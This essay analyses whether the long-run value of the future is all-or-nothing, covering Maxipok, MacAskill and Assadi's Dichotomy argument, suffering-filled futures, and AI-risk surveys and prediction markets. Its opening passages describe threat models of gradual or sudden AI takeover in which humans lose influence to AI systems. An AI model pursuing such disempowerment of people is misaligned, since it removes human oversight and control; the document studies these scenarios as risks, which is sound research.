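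A gradual decline can become irreversible without any dramatic event. Suppose that people start out making all important decisions, that their share falls by 2% of its current value every year, and that they can reverse the trend only while they still make at least a quarter of the decisions. They lose that ability in the 69th year, when their share falls from 25.3% to 24.8%. If the share also goes up and down by a couple of points for other reasons, nobody could tell from the figures when they crossed that threshold. The geographer Jared Diamond, whom Bostrom cites, uses the term "creeping normalcy" for slow trends hidden by such fluctuations. People may accept a loss in small steps that they would have fought if it had come all at once.

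Gradual loss of influence could lead to one outcome or many, depending on what happens after the point of no return. If people need influence to protect what they have left, their share will probably keep falling until it is close to zero, making that state an attractor. But if an AGI enforces laws that protect people's remaining rights, or if AIs find it useful to respect human property, the decline could stop at 20%, 10% or 3%. A sudden takeover could also end at any of these shares if the AIs chose to leave people some influence.

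How fast the change happens matters more for prevention. A gradual decline would give people decades to act, but in any particular year, waiting one more year would seem to do little harm.

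## Whether the value of the future is all or nothing

Even if civilization could lock in any of a thousand constitutions, the future under each one might be worth either almost nothing or nearly as much as the best possible future. The argument over this goes back at least to a 2013 exchange between Bostrom and the philosopher Nick Beckstead.

Bostrom argued that the future could contain so much value that anyone who wants to do good impartially should follow a rule of thumb he called Maxipok. The rule is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential.

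Beckstead agreed that the long-run future matters most, but pointed out that preventing such a catastrophe is only one way to change it. Values, social norms and political systems can also last a very long time. The US Constitution, for example, could easily have been different, and it is now hard to change. Preventing extinction would obviously be better than making the future a millionth better, but progress on the bigger problem may be so much harder that working on it does no more good. Beckstead concluded that people who care about the distant future should consider lasting improvements of every size.

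Bostrom replied that we can always make a principle more likely to be right by weakening it, until it becomes "do what is best", which is true but useless. He added that getting stuck forever in a radically worse state already counts as an existential catastrophe. But he accepted that the concept is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and would be "a less useful tool" if they varied continuously. He thought extinction was quite all-or-nothing, and mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best path over time. Beckstead thought we would have to be highly confident in this idea before the size of the future could show that reducing existential risk should take priority.

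The word "drastic" doesn't specify how much must be lost. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, measured against immediate and painless extinction. She says that "large" could reasonably mean 90% or 50%, so an event that destroys 60% would count under one threshold but not the other. The choice of threshold wouldn't matter if every lasting change left the future either nearly worthless or nearly perfect, because no loss would fall between 50% and 90%. But if losses can be of any size, two people who both follow Maxipok may be trying to prevent different things.

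### Splitting an action's effect in two

MacAskill and Assadi made the dispute more precise in January 2026. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which somebody simply wastes the time or money. Let Px be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if we take the action, and Pb the same probability under the baseline. Let Kx be the expected value of the future if we take the action and there is no catastrophe, and Kb the same under the baseline. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the action adds PxKx − PbKb. Adding and subtracting PxKb splits this into two parts:

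(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

They call the part before the plus sign the existential impact, which comes from changing the odds of catastrophe. The rest is the trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe.

In one example, small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. Governments can form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0. But it would also reduce moral and cultural diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilization 5% less valuable at all later times. The probability of survival would rise from 0.99 (Pb) to 1 (Px), while the value of the future given survival would fall from 1 (Kb) to 0.95 (Kx). The existential impact, from the change in survival odds, is +0.01, and the trajectory impact, from the change in value, is −0.05, for a total of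 −0.04. A follower of Maxipok would still form the world government because it removes the risk of extinction.

The result depends on the numbers. The world government would be worth having if the risk were more than 5%. It would also be worth having if the 1% risk came back every century and nothing else could remove it, because the risk of extinction over six centuries would then be about 5.9%. The example shows that Maxipok can go wrong, but we would need to know how common such cases are before giving it up.

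### What Maxipok needs

Maxipok would be safe if trajectory impacts were always small. MacAskill and Assadi therefore examine a claim they call Dichotomy, which is about the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe. According to Dichotomy, the distribution of this difference over possible futures is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". The difference has a substantial probability of being low or near zero, a substantial probability of being some high value, and little probability of falling in between. Under Dichotomy, we also can't do anything to move the future outside these two clusters.

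Dichotomy is a stronger claim than a forecast with two clusters. A forecaster who expects either disaster or near-perfection by default would still reject Dichotomy if she thought a treaty could produce something in the middle.

MacAskill and Assadi add two assumptions to get from Dichotomy to Maxipok. The first is that we can meaningfully change the probability of the catastrophe cluster. The second is that value varies very little within a cluster compared with the gap between the clusters. Their restated version of Maxipok says that, in decisions where the long-run stakes are highest, any action that is near-best overall must be close to near-best in its existential impact. For example, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact would need at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

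They call the two assumptions fairly innocuous, but the assumptions are only compatible if the clusters are narrow compared with both the gap between them and how far we can shift the odds. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 50% and the upper cluster runs from 0.98 to 1. Raising the value of surviving futures from 0.98 to 1 adds 0.01, about as much as cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. If we could cut the risk by at most a tenth of a point, raising the value of surviving futures would be about ten times as valuable.

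### A wide basin around the best societies

The oldest argument for Dichotomy is Bostrom's remark that good civilizations would approach the best path. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean roughly that any civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve 90%. A wide range of societies would then develop into the best ones.

For this to work, people in any society past the threshold must find out what is good, want to bring it about, and be able to do so. Any of these could fail. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or he might avoid learning it so that his goals don't change. Later generations might agree on what is best but be unable to bring it about because of something earlier generations locked in.

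There is a more interesting version of the argument that assumes only a weak desire to do good. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on doing good. Each extra dollar she spends on herself adds less than the last, while each dollar spent on doing good adds the same amount. For example, let U = 100 ln(x) + y, with both amounts in thousands of dollars. The hundred-thousandth dollar she spends on herself is worth as much to her as a dollar spent on doing good, so she keeps the first $100,000 and gives away the rest. With an income of $100,000, she gives nothing. With $200,000, she gives half, and with $100 million, 99.9%. If she cared a thousand times less about doing good, she would keep the first $100 million, but out of $100 billion she would still give away 99.9%. If future people are extremely rich, most resources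 could go to moral ends even though nobody is especially generous.

But some selfish desires may not level off either. People might want to live as long as possible, or to own as many star systems as they can. Competition for status can also use up any amount of wealth. One person who wants to be the richest is satisfied once she is, but if a million people want this, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all.

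The larger problem is that people's moral goals may be mistaken. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a civilization that builds endless temples to its favorite god. A commenter on the forum summary of their paper offers a partial answer. If people who want to do whatever is right, but aren't sure what that is, share all their evidence, they should come to similar beliefs about it and so aim for similar futures. This wouldn't work if one person simply wants to help chickens and another cows, because no fact would settle their disagreement.

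Results of this kind usually assume that people start with the same prior beliefs and differ only in their evidence, which seems doubtful in ethics. Even if the commenter is right, people could all agree and be wrong. Their agreement would still produce a cluster of similar futures, but those futures might all be built on the same mistake.

### A ceiling on value

Another argument for Dichotomy is that nearly every future in which humanity survives is about as good as a future can be. This could be true if value has an upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi discuss a version in which a future's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, put through a function that always rises but never passes that limit, such as the hyperbolic tangent.

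Suppose we measure total wellbeing in units for which value = tanh(total). A total of 0.1 gives a value of about 0.1, a total of 1 gives 0.76, and a total of 3 gives 0.995. If wellbeing up to now adds up to 0.1, and every future without an early extinction brings the total to between 3 and a trillion, then all those futures have values between 0.995 and 1, despite the enormous differences in their totals.

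A ceiling on value fits many people's intuitions. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, with flourishing science, hardly any suffering, and nature restored. Intuitively, we shouldn't give up this future for a 0.1% chance of a better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, however good the better one would be. A ceiling also avoids the conclusion that we should accept huge losses for a tiny chance of a large enough benefit.

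But the ceiling has to be at the right height. If it is too low, the world is already close to it, so a long future can add little value. If it is too high, many surviving civilizations will fall well short. In the example, civilizations that bring the total only to between 0.3 and 1 would have values from 0.29 to 0.76, between the two extremes.

If value depends on everyone's total wellbeing, a ceiling also makes what we should do today depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt and how many happy aliens there are. MacAskill and Assadi find this absurd. This dependence also undermines the argument for Dichotomy, which is about the difference that we make. Suppose aliens have already brought the total to 2, and humanity can add at most 0.01. The tanh curve is almost straight over such a short stretch, so adding half of that maximum adds about 50.2% as much value as adding all of it,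 and the ceiling barely bunches surviving futures together.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give a different reason to doubt that good futures are easy to reach. They list ways even a common-sense utopia could lose most of its potential value without anyone in it noticing. Its people might stay in one solar system when a galaxy could have held billions of times as many flourishing lives. They might treat conscious digital beings as property, or give them full voting rights, so that digital beings soon outnumber humans and control society, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. They might fill their society with blissful beings that have no friendships, knowledge or freedom, or promote friendship and knowledge when only bliss matters.

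Not everyone will see all of these as losses. Someone who doesn't care how many people exist won't mind if civilization stays small. And if common-sense utopia misses most of the possible value, it is worth less than half as much as the best feasible future. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, that makes it worse than a gamble with a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction. They admit that this isn't intuitive, though they end up accepting it for many futures that seem wonderful.

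### The best uses of resources

Dichotomy could also be true without convergence or a ceiling, if the best use of resources is far better than nearly everything else people are likely to do with them. MacAskill and Assadi call this the Extremity of the Best. "Valorium" is their name for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If only pleasure matters, for example, valorium might be the kind of computer that produces the most pleasure per joule. If the Extremity of the Best is true, a civilization that makes something other than valorium has a future worth close to nothing compared with one that makes it.

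Their exact version of the Extremity of the Best compares the average efficiency of two groups of uses. The first group contains the best uses, meaning those at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient one. The second contains likely uses that have positive value but fall clearly short of the best. The claim is true if the second group's average is less than a thousandth of the first group's.

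Some evidence suggests that experiences vary this much. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments before his epileptic seizures. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and many gave much higher ratios. However, the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical strength, and pleasure may do the same. Both could be true, since holding a newborn child may be vastly better than eating ice cream even if holding twins is less than twice as good as holding one baby.

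MacAskill and Assadi also ask whether you would rather have ten years as good as the best experiences of your life, or three days of the best experience that any being could have, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about a 1,200th of ten years. So if you prefer the ten years, and you simply add up the value of each moment, you think the best possible experience is at most about 1,200 times as good as your own best.

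This is weak evidence, since nobody can imagine the best possible experience. People didn't evolve to be happy, and evolution may have made pain stronger than joy because an animal can lose all its chances of having offspring in a minute but can hardly gain as much in that time. That reason wouldn't apply to designed minds. MacAskill and Assadi stay agnostic about the Extremity of the Best, which seems right. If knowledge or beauty matters as well as pleasure, it is even harder to say whether the best use is a thousand times better than an ordinary one.

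### A nearly binary forecast

Some people expect the value of the future to be almost all or nothing. Zach Stein-Perlman replied to Grilo's (2022) *How binary is longterm value?* with a link to a short LessWrong post he had written. In it, he gives substantial probability to futures worth at least 99% of the best one, substantial probability to futures worth between −1% and 1% of it, and little to anything else. He calls this a rough heuristic and assumes that value is roughly proportional to the resources people use well.

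His reasoning combines convergence with the Extremity of the Best. In the good futures, people create superintelligence, develop all the important technologies, work out ethics, and then use their resources accordingly. He expects almost all civilizations that do this to have nearly the same technology and reach the same moral conclusions. A civilization that pursues something else will produce hardly any value by accident, because a process designed to make one thing efficiently makes very little of anything else.

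Charlie Guthmann objected in Grilo's thread that 99% is a very demanding standard. He argued that either one society would have to control everything humanity can reach, or all the societies in it would have to share the right values and avoid fighting. This would have to happen within about the first 1% of the time available, or the delay alone would lose more than 1% of the future. Stein-Perlman replied that he expects strong coordination and expects things to happen fast on an astronomical timescale. He also said that the "optimal" future should mean the one where humanity acts as well as it can, so unavoidable delays wouldn't count against it.

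Guthmann's point about delay seems weaker than the one about coordination, because a million years of preparation is a tiny part of a future that lasts billions. If two powers with different values agree to split the resources equally, the future may be worth about half as much as the best one. Stein-Perlman considers such bargains unlikely because he expects either a single dominant power or convergence.

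William Kiely gave another reason to expect a nearly binary future. He thinks the economy could eventually become about 10^40 times as large as today's. With so many orders of magnitude, he finds it hard to make a plausible forecast in which value isn't roughly binary. Grilo answered that a forecast could follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with its median near 10^15 and its 95th percentile around 10^42, in Kiely's units of trillions of dollars. If we cut that distribution off at 10^42 and call that the best possible future, about 98.5% of the probability lies below 1% of that value, and only about 0.003% lies above 99% of it.

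That forecast leaves the middle nearly empty, as Kiely expected, but it has one cluster instead of two. A wide range of magnitudes is a reason to expect many futures near zero, but not many near the maximum. To expect those, we need an argument that people will deliberately aim for the best future and reach it. Kiely puts a lot of probability near the maximum but says he hasn't explained why.

### Dividing the resources

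MacAskill and Assadi also give two arguments against Dichotomy that apply however someone defends it. One is that different groups may end up with different shares of the universe's resources. Even if valorium is a thousand times better than everything else, a future in which valorium makers control 30% of the resources is worth about 30% of the best one. Their share could be anything from none to all. People may also divide their own resources, using some for valorium and the rest for themselves.

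If so, giving people with better values slightly more influence before anyone divides up space could slightly improve the whole future. This would be a trajectory impact, since it involves no catastrophe.

A commenter replied that division could support Dichotomy if there are enough groups. The average over a vast number of territories would be predictable, as it was for the 100 countries in the automation example. All surviving civilizations would then have about the same total value, and avoiding extinction before the division would matter most.

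To test this, suppose each group has a 30% chance of making valorium, all groups have equal shares, and everything else is worthless. With four groups, the value of the future is 0, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the best, with probabilities of about 24%, 41%, 26%, 8% and 1%, so the outcomes are spread out and mostly middling. With 10,000 independent groups, the value has a 95% chance of falling between about 29% and 31%. The commenter is right that having many groups produces two clusters, one at extinction and one near 30%.

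But the groups probably wouldn't be independent, because they would all come from the same civilization, with the same history and perhaps the same AI advisers. If the correlation between any two groups is 0.2, the total has a standard deviation of at least 20 percentage points, no matter how many groups there are. A forecaster who isn't sure about the 30% would have to spread her probabilities further.

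Two clusters also wouldn't be enough to justify Maxipok if we could raise the value of the upper one. Suppose the chance of avoiding extinction is 80%, and a change in education or law before the groups separate raises each group's chance of making valorium from 30% to 33%. This adds 0.024 to the expected value, as much as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 88%. The commenter thought the average would be hard to influence. That is plausible once there are thousands of separate groups, but less so while they still share one planet.

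### Averaging over theories

The other general argument is that nobody knows which of these theories is right. Suppose a forecaster considers two of them. The first implies only a 5% chance that the future's value will lie between 10% and 90% of the best. The second spreads value evenly, so the chance is 80%. If she thinks the two theories are equally likely, her overall probability for that range is 42.5%. Even if she is 80% confident in the first, it is still 20%. So someone who relies on Dichotomy has to be very confident in it.

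MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge a gap in this argument. The average assumes that the best future is equally good under both theories. If the best future under the two-cluster theory were a thousand times better than the best under the even-spread theory, every future under the even-spread theory would fall within the lowest 0.1% of a scale covering both. The forecast would then have two clusters again.

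Neither the argument from convergence nor the argument from a ceiling clearly shows that the stakes are higher if Dichotomy is true. On convergence, someone might say that societies will converge on the good if there are objective moral facts, and that much less is at stake if there aren't. But people could know the moral facts and ignore them, and it is unclear why less would be at stake if there were none. Higher stakes are also hard to defend on the argument from a ceiling, because the best futures are less special if most surviving civilizations reach the ceiling.

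The Extremity of the Best is the hardest case. To compare moral theories, we need a common unit, and there is no agreement on how to choose one. We could assume, for example, that stubbing your toe is equally bad under every theory. In that unit, the best future is much better if the Extremity of the Best is true, so we would give the theory more weight than its probability alone would. But if we instead assume that the difference in value between the best possible future and a worthless one is the same under every theory, the stakes are equal by definition.

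MacAskill and Assadi object that the stubbed-toe method lets unlikely, extreme theories dominate. Suppose you give a 90% chance to a theory on which the best use of resources is 10 times as good as ordinary uses, 9% to one on which it is 1,000 times as good, and 0.9% to one on which it is 100,000 times as good. These theories contribute 9, 90 and 900 to the expected ratio, so the least likely one counts most. If we keep adding more extreme theories in the same way, the total grows without limit, and the most extreme theory anyone can think of would in effect determine every decision. This is a good reason to distrust the method, though it doesn't establish which method is right.

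### Futures worse than extinction

A two-way scheme has no separate category for futures that contain more suffering than happiness. Under Maxipok, extinction and a galaxy full of misery both count as outcomes that aren't OK.

Suppose there is an 80% chance of a good future worth 1, a 19% chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 1% chance of a terrible future worth −50. The expected value is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Halving the chance of the terrible future, and making extinction half a percentage point more likely instead, would add 0.25. Replacing all of the extinction risk with good futures would add only 0.19. Yet the first change leaves the probability of an OK outcome at 80%, so a follower of Maxipok would see no benefit in it.

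The formula from earlier misses this too, because it sets the value of all catastrophes to zero. Let Dx be the expected value of the future if we take the action and there is a catastrophe, and Db the same under the baseline. The action then adds

(Px − Pb)(Kb − Db) + Px(Kx − Kb) + (1 − Px)(Dx − Db)

The last term is the benefit of making catastrophes less bad. In the example, it is the only term that isn't zero.

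If the terrible future were worth −1 instead of −50, halving its probability would add only 0.005. The benefit of making such futures less likely therefore depends heavily on how bad they could get, which may have no limit even if the value of good futures does. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which all the resources of the solar system support beings in extreme suffering. Someone can take a gamble that either ends civilization painlessly before this happens or makes the suffering population ten times as large. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. (MacAskill and Assadi write that the chance of a painless end should be below 0.1, but that limit actually applies to the chance of the larger suffering population.) They find it fairly plausible that badness grows in this way without limit.

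This is a difficulty for anyone who defends Dichotomy with a ceiling on value. Bad futures could lie anywhere from slightly below zero to enormously negative, with no reason to cluster. About 10^22 star systems are within reach. If one happy solar system is close to the ceiling, while suffering adds up without limit, even a tiny chance that the whole reachable universe fills with suffering would make survival bad on average. MacAskill and Assadi treat this as a problem for the theory, since Maxipok is supposed to favor survival.

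Views differ on how likely such futures are. Stein-Perlman says he can't reasonably imagine a civilization that optimizes for what is bad. MacAskill and Assadi expect that a few future actors may deliberately try to maximize the bad, though far fewer than will try to maximize the good. A commenter on the forum summary thought that few beings would remain in lives not worth living if they were free to stop existing, but made an exception for suffering that somebody creates as a threat. This argument assumes that the beings are free, and digital beings owned as property might not be.

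Some people doubt that early extinction would be so bad, for example because they give much more weight to suffering than to happiness. Greaves notes that they would need a different benchmark for existential catastrophe than "about as bad as extinction". Bostrom had already written in his 2013 reply that reducing the probability of futures with negative value was obviously important, and that the simple concept of existential risk didn't capture every such consideration.

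### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, and a rule of thumb can be useful without always being right. Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, complains that it makes no sense to call such a rule false. He thinks we should ask how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might follow. He also thinks MacAskill and Assadi chose an especially strong version of Maxipok, which needs an especially strong version of Dichotomy to support it, and he doubts that Bostrom would have accepted either.

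He finds a weaker claim more plausible. He suggests that most of the things civilization could lock in that would predictably make the long-run future worse would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had, and so would count as existential catastrophes themselves. He accepts some exceptions, such as splitting the universe equally between a civilization that uses it well and one that doesn't.

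This claim doesn't specify how likely the exceptions are. Suppose there are ten possible lock-ins. Nine would each destroy 95% of the future's value, and one would destroy 30%. If each has a 1% chance of happening, the nine severe ones account for about 97% of the expected loss, and Maxipok is an excellent guide. But if the mild one instead has a 30% chance, it accounts for slightly more than half. So "most" has to mean most of the expected loss, and we can't establish that by counting types of lock-in.

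Cotton-Barratt also wanted more than proof that better actions than Maxipok's sometimes exist. People who give up the rule need practical guidance for finding those actions, and some reason to think they would do better by looking for them. MacAskill and Assadi suggest working on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. They also suggest adding clauses to major treaties that require countries to approve them again later, temporarily banning claims on resources in space, and encouraging moral debate before anything becomes permanent. But they don't show that following this advice would do more good than following Maxipok.

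Maxipok also has a political advantage. One commenter pointed out that the US, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values should last. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), OscarD suggested that more people are willing to help prevent extinction than to improve the long-run future in other ways. This makes work on extinction easier, but it also leaves fewer people working on values, so an extra person may achieve more by working on values. MacAskill agreed with this framing.

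If catastrophes are worth zero, the expected value of the future is P × K, where P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K is the expected value if we do. Moorhouse and MacAskill think P is closer to its maximum than K is. Suppose P is 80% and K is 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Raising P to 100% would increase the total from 0.08 to 0.10, while raising K by the same 20 points, to 30%, would increase it to 0.24. If K were 90% instead, raising P to 100% would increase the total from 0.72 to 0.90, while raising K to 100% would increase it only to 0.80. But these figures show only the possible gains. Raising K by one point might take far more work than raising P by one, and nobody has good estimates of either.

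## What surveys and prediction markets show

Thousands of AI researchers have given probabilities for different outcomes from advanced AI, and a few hundred people have forecast or bet on Aaronson and Barak's five worlds. Most published figures are averages or medians over many people. To find out whether anyone expects the outcomes to fall into separate clusters, we need each person's probabilities, including those for the outcomes in between.

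### Five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) presents the results of the fourth edition. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses, got 2,052 responses (about 10%), and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It collected the answers in December 2024, more than 18 months before publishing them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

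One question in the series is about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divide 100% probability among five descriptions of its long-run impact on humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers for 2016, when 352 people took part. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the medians and means of 2,704 responses in 2023.

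| Long-run impact | Median, 2016 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 9% |

The medians for 2023 add up to only 75%, because the median respondent for one outcome needn't be the median respondent for another. The medians together therefore needn't match any respondent's forecast. The means do add up to 100%. They have a single peak at "on balance good", with a total of 32% on the two extreme outcomes and 68% on those between them.

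Individual forecasts could still look quite different from the mean. A sizeable minority might have put nearly everything at the two extremes while the rest put nearly everything in the middle. Or everybody might have answered 23, 29, 21, 18 and 9, in which case nobody's forecast has two clusters. If a U-shaped forecast is one that gives at least 20% to each extreme and no more than 20% to the three middle outcomes combined, then the share of respondents who had one could be anywhere from zero to about 40%. It can't be higher because each such forecast puts at least 80% on the extremes, and the average is only 32%. AI Impacts has charted 800 randomly chosen responses with one bar per person, which is the kind of data needed to count U-shaped forecasts.

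AI Impacts' *2023 AI survey of 2778 six things* reports that few individual respondents were confident optimists or pessimists, and that high hopes and dire concerns usually occurred together in the same person. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Many people's forecasts are therefore wide, but a wide forecast can have a single peak. For example, someone who gives 10%, 25%, 40%, 20% and 5% to the five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, is one of these optimists, but she considers a neutral outcome most likely. The other optimists, slightly more than a third of all respondents, gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, so their forecasts can't have had much of a peak there.

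The labels also make it hard to test claims about value. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases and double everyone's income might call that extremely good, and so might someone who expects a galaxy full of flourishing minds. Both answers count towards the same 23%, although the first future could be worth almost nothing compared with the second on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale. The survey therefore doesn't show whether researchers accept Dichotomy.

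### How many researchers expect doom

AI Impacts also asks how likely it is that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Portfolio, the mean answer in the latest edition was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, which 1,489 people answered, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

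This sample may include a small camp of researchers who are nearly sure of disaster, but it can't include a large one. The mean of the pooled answers was 18.2%. A quarter of respondents answered between 10% and 25%, and another quarter answered 25% or more. If everyone in those two groups had given the lowest answer allowed, and everyone else had answered zero, the mean would be about 9%. That leaves about 9 points for higher answers, and moving one respondent in a hundred from 25% to 90% raises the mean by 0.65 points. So at most about 14% of respondents can have given doom a 90% chance or more.

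It is unclear how far we should trust the exact numbers. In the same survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year when the chance of high-level machine intelligence reaches 50%. When asked instead when all occupations could be automated, they gave 2098. This 56-year gap is hard to explain, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may be part of the reason.

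### A divided group may contain no divided forecasts

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the chance of doom, from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The list shows how much people disagree on one question, but not how any of them distributes probability over outcomes. It therefore isn't evidence that the future itself is all or nothing, though people often read such lists that way.

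Suppose 50 people give doom a 1% chance and another 50 give it 90%. A chart of their answers has two tall peaks. Suppose also that they all expect a fairly ordinary, mixed future if there is no doom, and give utopia no chance. The first group then puts 99% of its probability on a mixed future, and the second puts 90% on doom. Averaging their forecasts gives 45.5% for doom and 54.5% for a mixed future, which is a much more even split than in anyone's own forecast.

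If everyone in a room gives a 50% chance to doom and a 50% chance to utopia, a chart of their probabilities of doom has a single peak at 50%. Yet each person's forecast is split between two distinct outcomes.

The people on the list are answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more generally. Its figure of 46% for Christiano covers any irreversible damage to humanity's future, with or without mass death. The list is also less sharply divided than its highest and lowest figures suggest, since five of the eleven people have figures between 10% and 30% and two are near 50%.

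Survey results also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, with a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers. People who choose to attend a talk on existential risk are presumably more worried than most. Other differences may also have contributed to the gap. The Harvard question added a condition about AI development being "unimpeded", people chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and more than two years had passed. If we pooled the two groups, we might well see two peaks, mostly because of how we had recruited people.

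People can also disagree widely without splitting into two camps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a question about whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. A quarter of experts gave this an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30%. These are probably the cut-offs for the highest and lowest quarters, which would mean the other half of the experts answered somewhere in between. Answers spread evenly from 0% to 100% would have similar cut-offs, at 75% and 25%.

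Disagreement between people can still make one person uncertain. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers largely agreed that AI agents will get better at coding and mathematics and eventually develop AI on their own, but their predictions diverged after that point. Someone who respects all 25 and doesn't know which is right might reasonably give some probability to each view. Her forecast could then have several clusters even if none of theirs does.

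### When a percentage is a share of votes

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported forecasts from LEAP, its panel whose members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with a good forecasting record. The average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030, with AI writing Pulitzer-worthy novels and doing years of research in days or weeks, and a 28% chance to slow progress, with AI still a useful assistant that hasn't transformed anything. That leaves 49% for something in between, so the forecast seems to peak in the middle.

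But the panelists hadn't given probabilities for the scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a forum post, criticized how the institute presented the results, and the institute corrected the wording. According to the new version, quoted in a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the state of AI in 2030 most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

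Two panelists could submit the same forecast while expecting very different outcomes. Suppose one is certain that AI in 2030 will be hard to classify, and that 23% of her colleagues will call it rapid, 28% slow and 49% something in between. Another is certain that the answer will be obvious to everybody, but doesn't know what it will be, and gives the same three numbers as probabilities. The first expects a single outcome that doesn't fit clearly into any category, while the second expects one of three clearly separate outcomes. The published averages are consistent with either view.

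The phrase "most closely mirrors" also assigns each future to the nearest scenario, so a world almost halfway between two scenarios counts fully towards the slightly closer one. This is a sensible way to settle a question, but the result doesn't show how close the future was to the boundary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round from April and May 2026 in which the institute asked again about rapid progress, and also about AI's overall impact on the US over the next 20 years.

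### Bets on the five worlds

The Metaculus forecasting question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) resolves at the start of 2050. In July 2025, 230 forecasters gave a combined probability of 51.8% to Futurama and AI-Dystopia, the two worlds in which AI transforms a great deal but civilization recognizably continues. By October, with 245 forecasters, that probability had risen to 56.2%.

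People have also bet on the list at Manifold, a site where they trade with play money called mana. It has at least two such markets, Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, with 77 traders, and Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?*, with 69. Here are the five worlds ordered roughly from worst to best, on the assumption that a fizzle leaves people about where they would have been anyway:

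| World | Metaculus, 230 forecasters | Manifold, 77 traders | Manifold, 69 traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 19% |

The probabilities in the three columns are distributed differently. The Metaculus figures have two peaks, with a dip at AI-Fizzle. In the larger Manifold market, the probability rises all the way to Singularia. In the smaller one, it is concentrated at the bottom and near the top.

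AI-Fizzle is the only world on the list in which AI disappoints, so the dip there doesn't show a gap between good and bad futures. The list has no place for a mixed result, in which AI transforms the economy and does about as much harm as good. A forecaster has to call that result either Futurama or AI-Dystopia, which pushes probability away from the middle even if she thinks a mixed result is the most likely.

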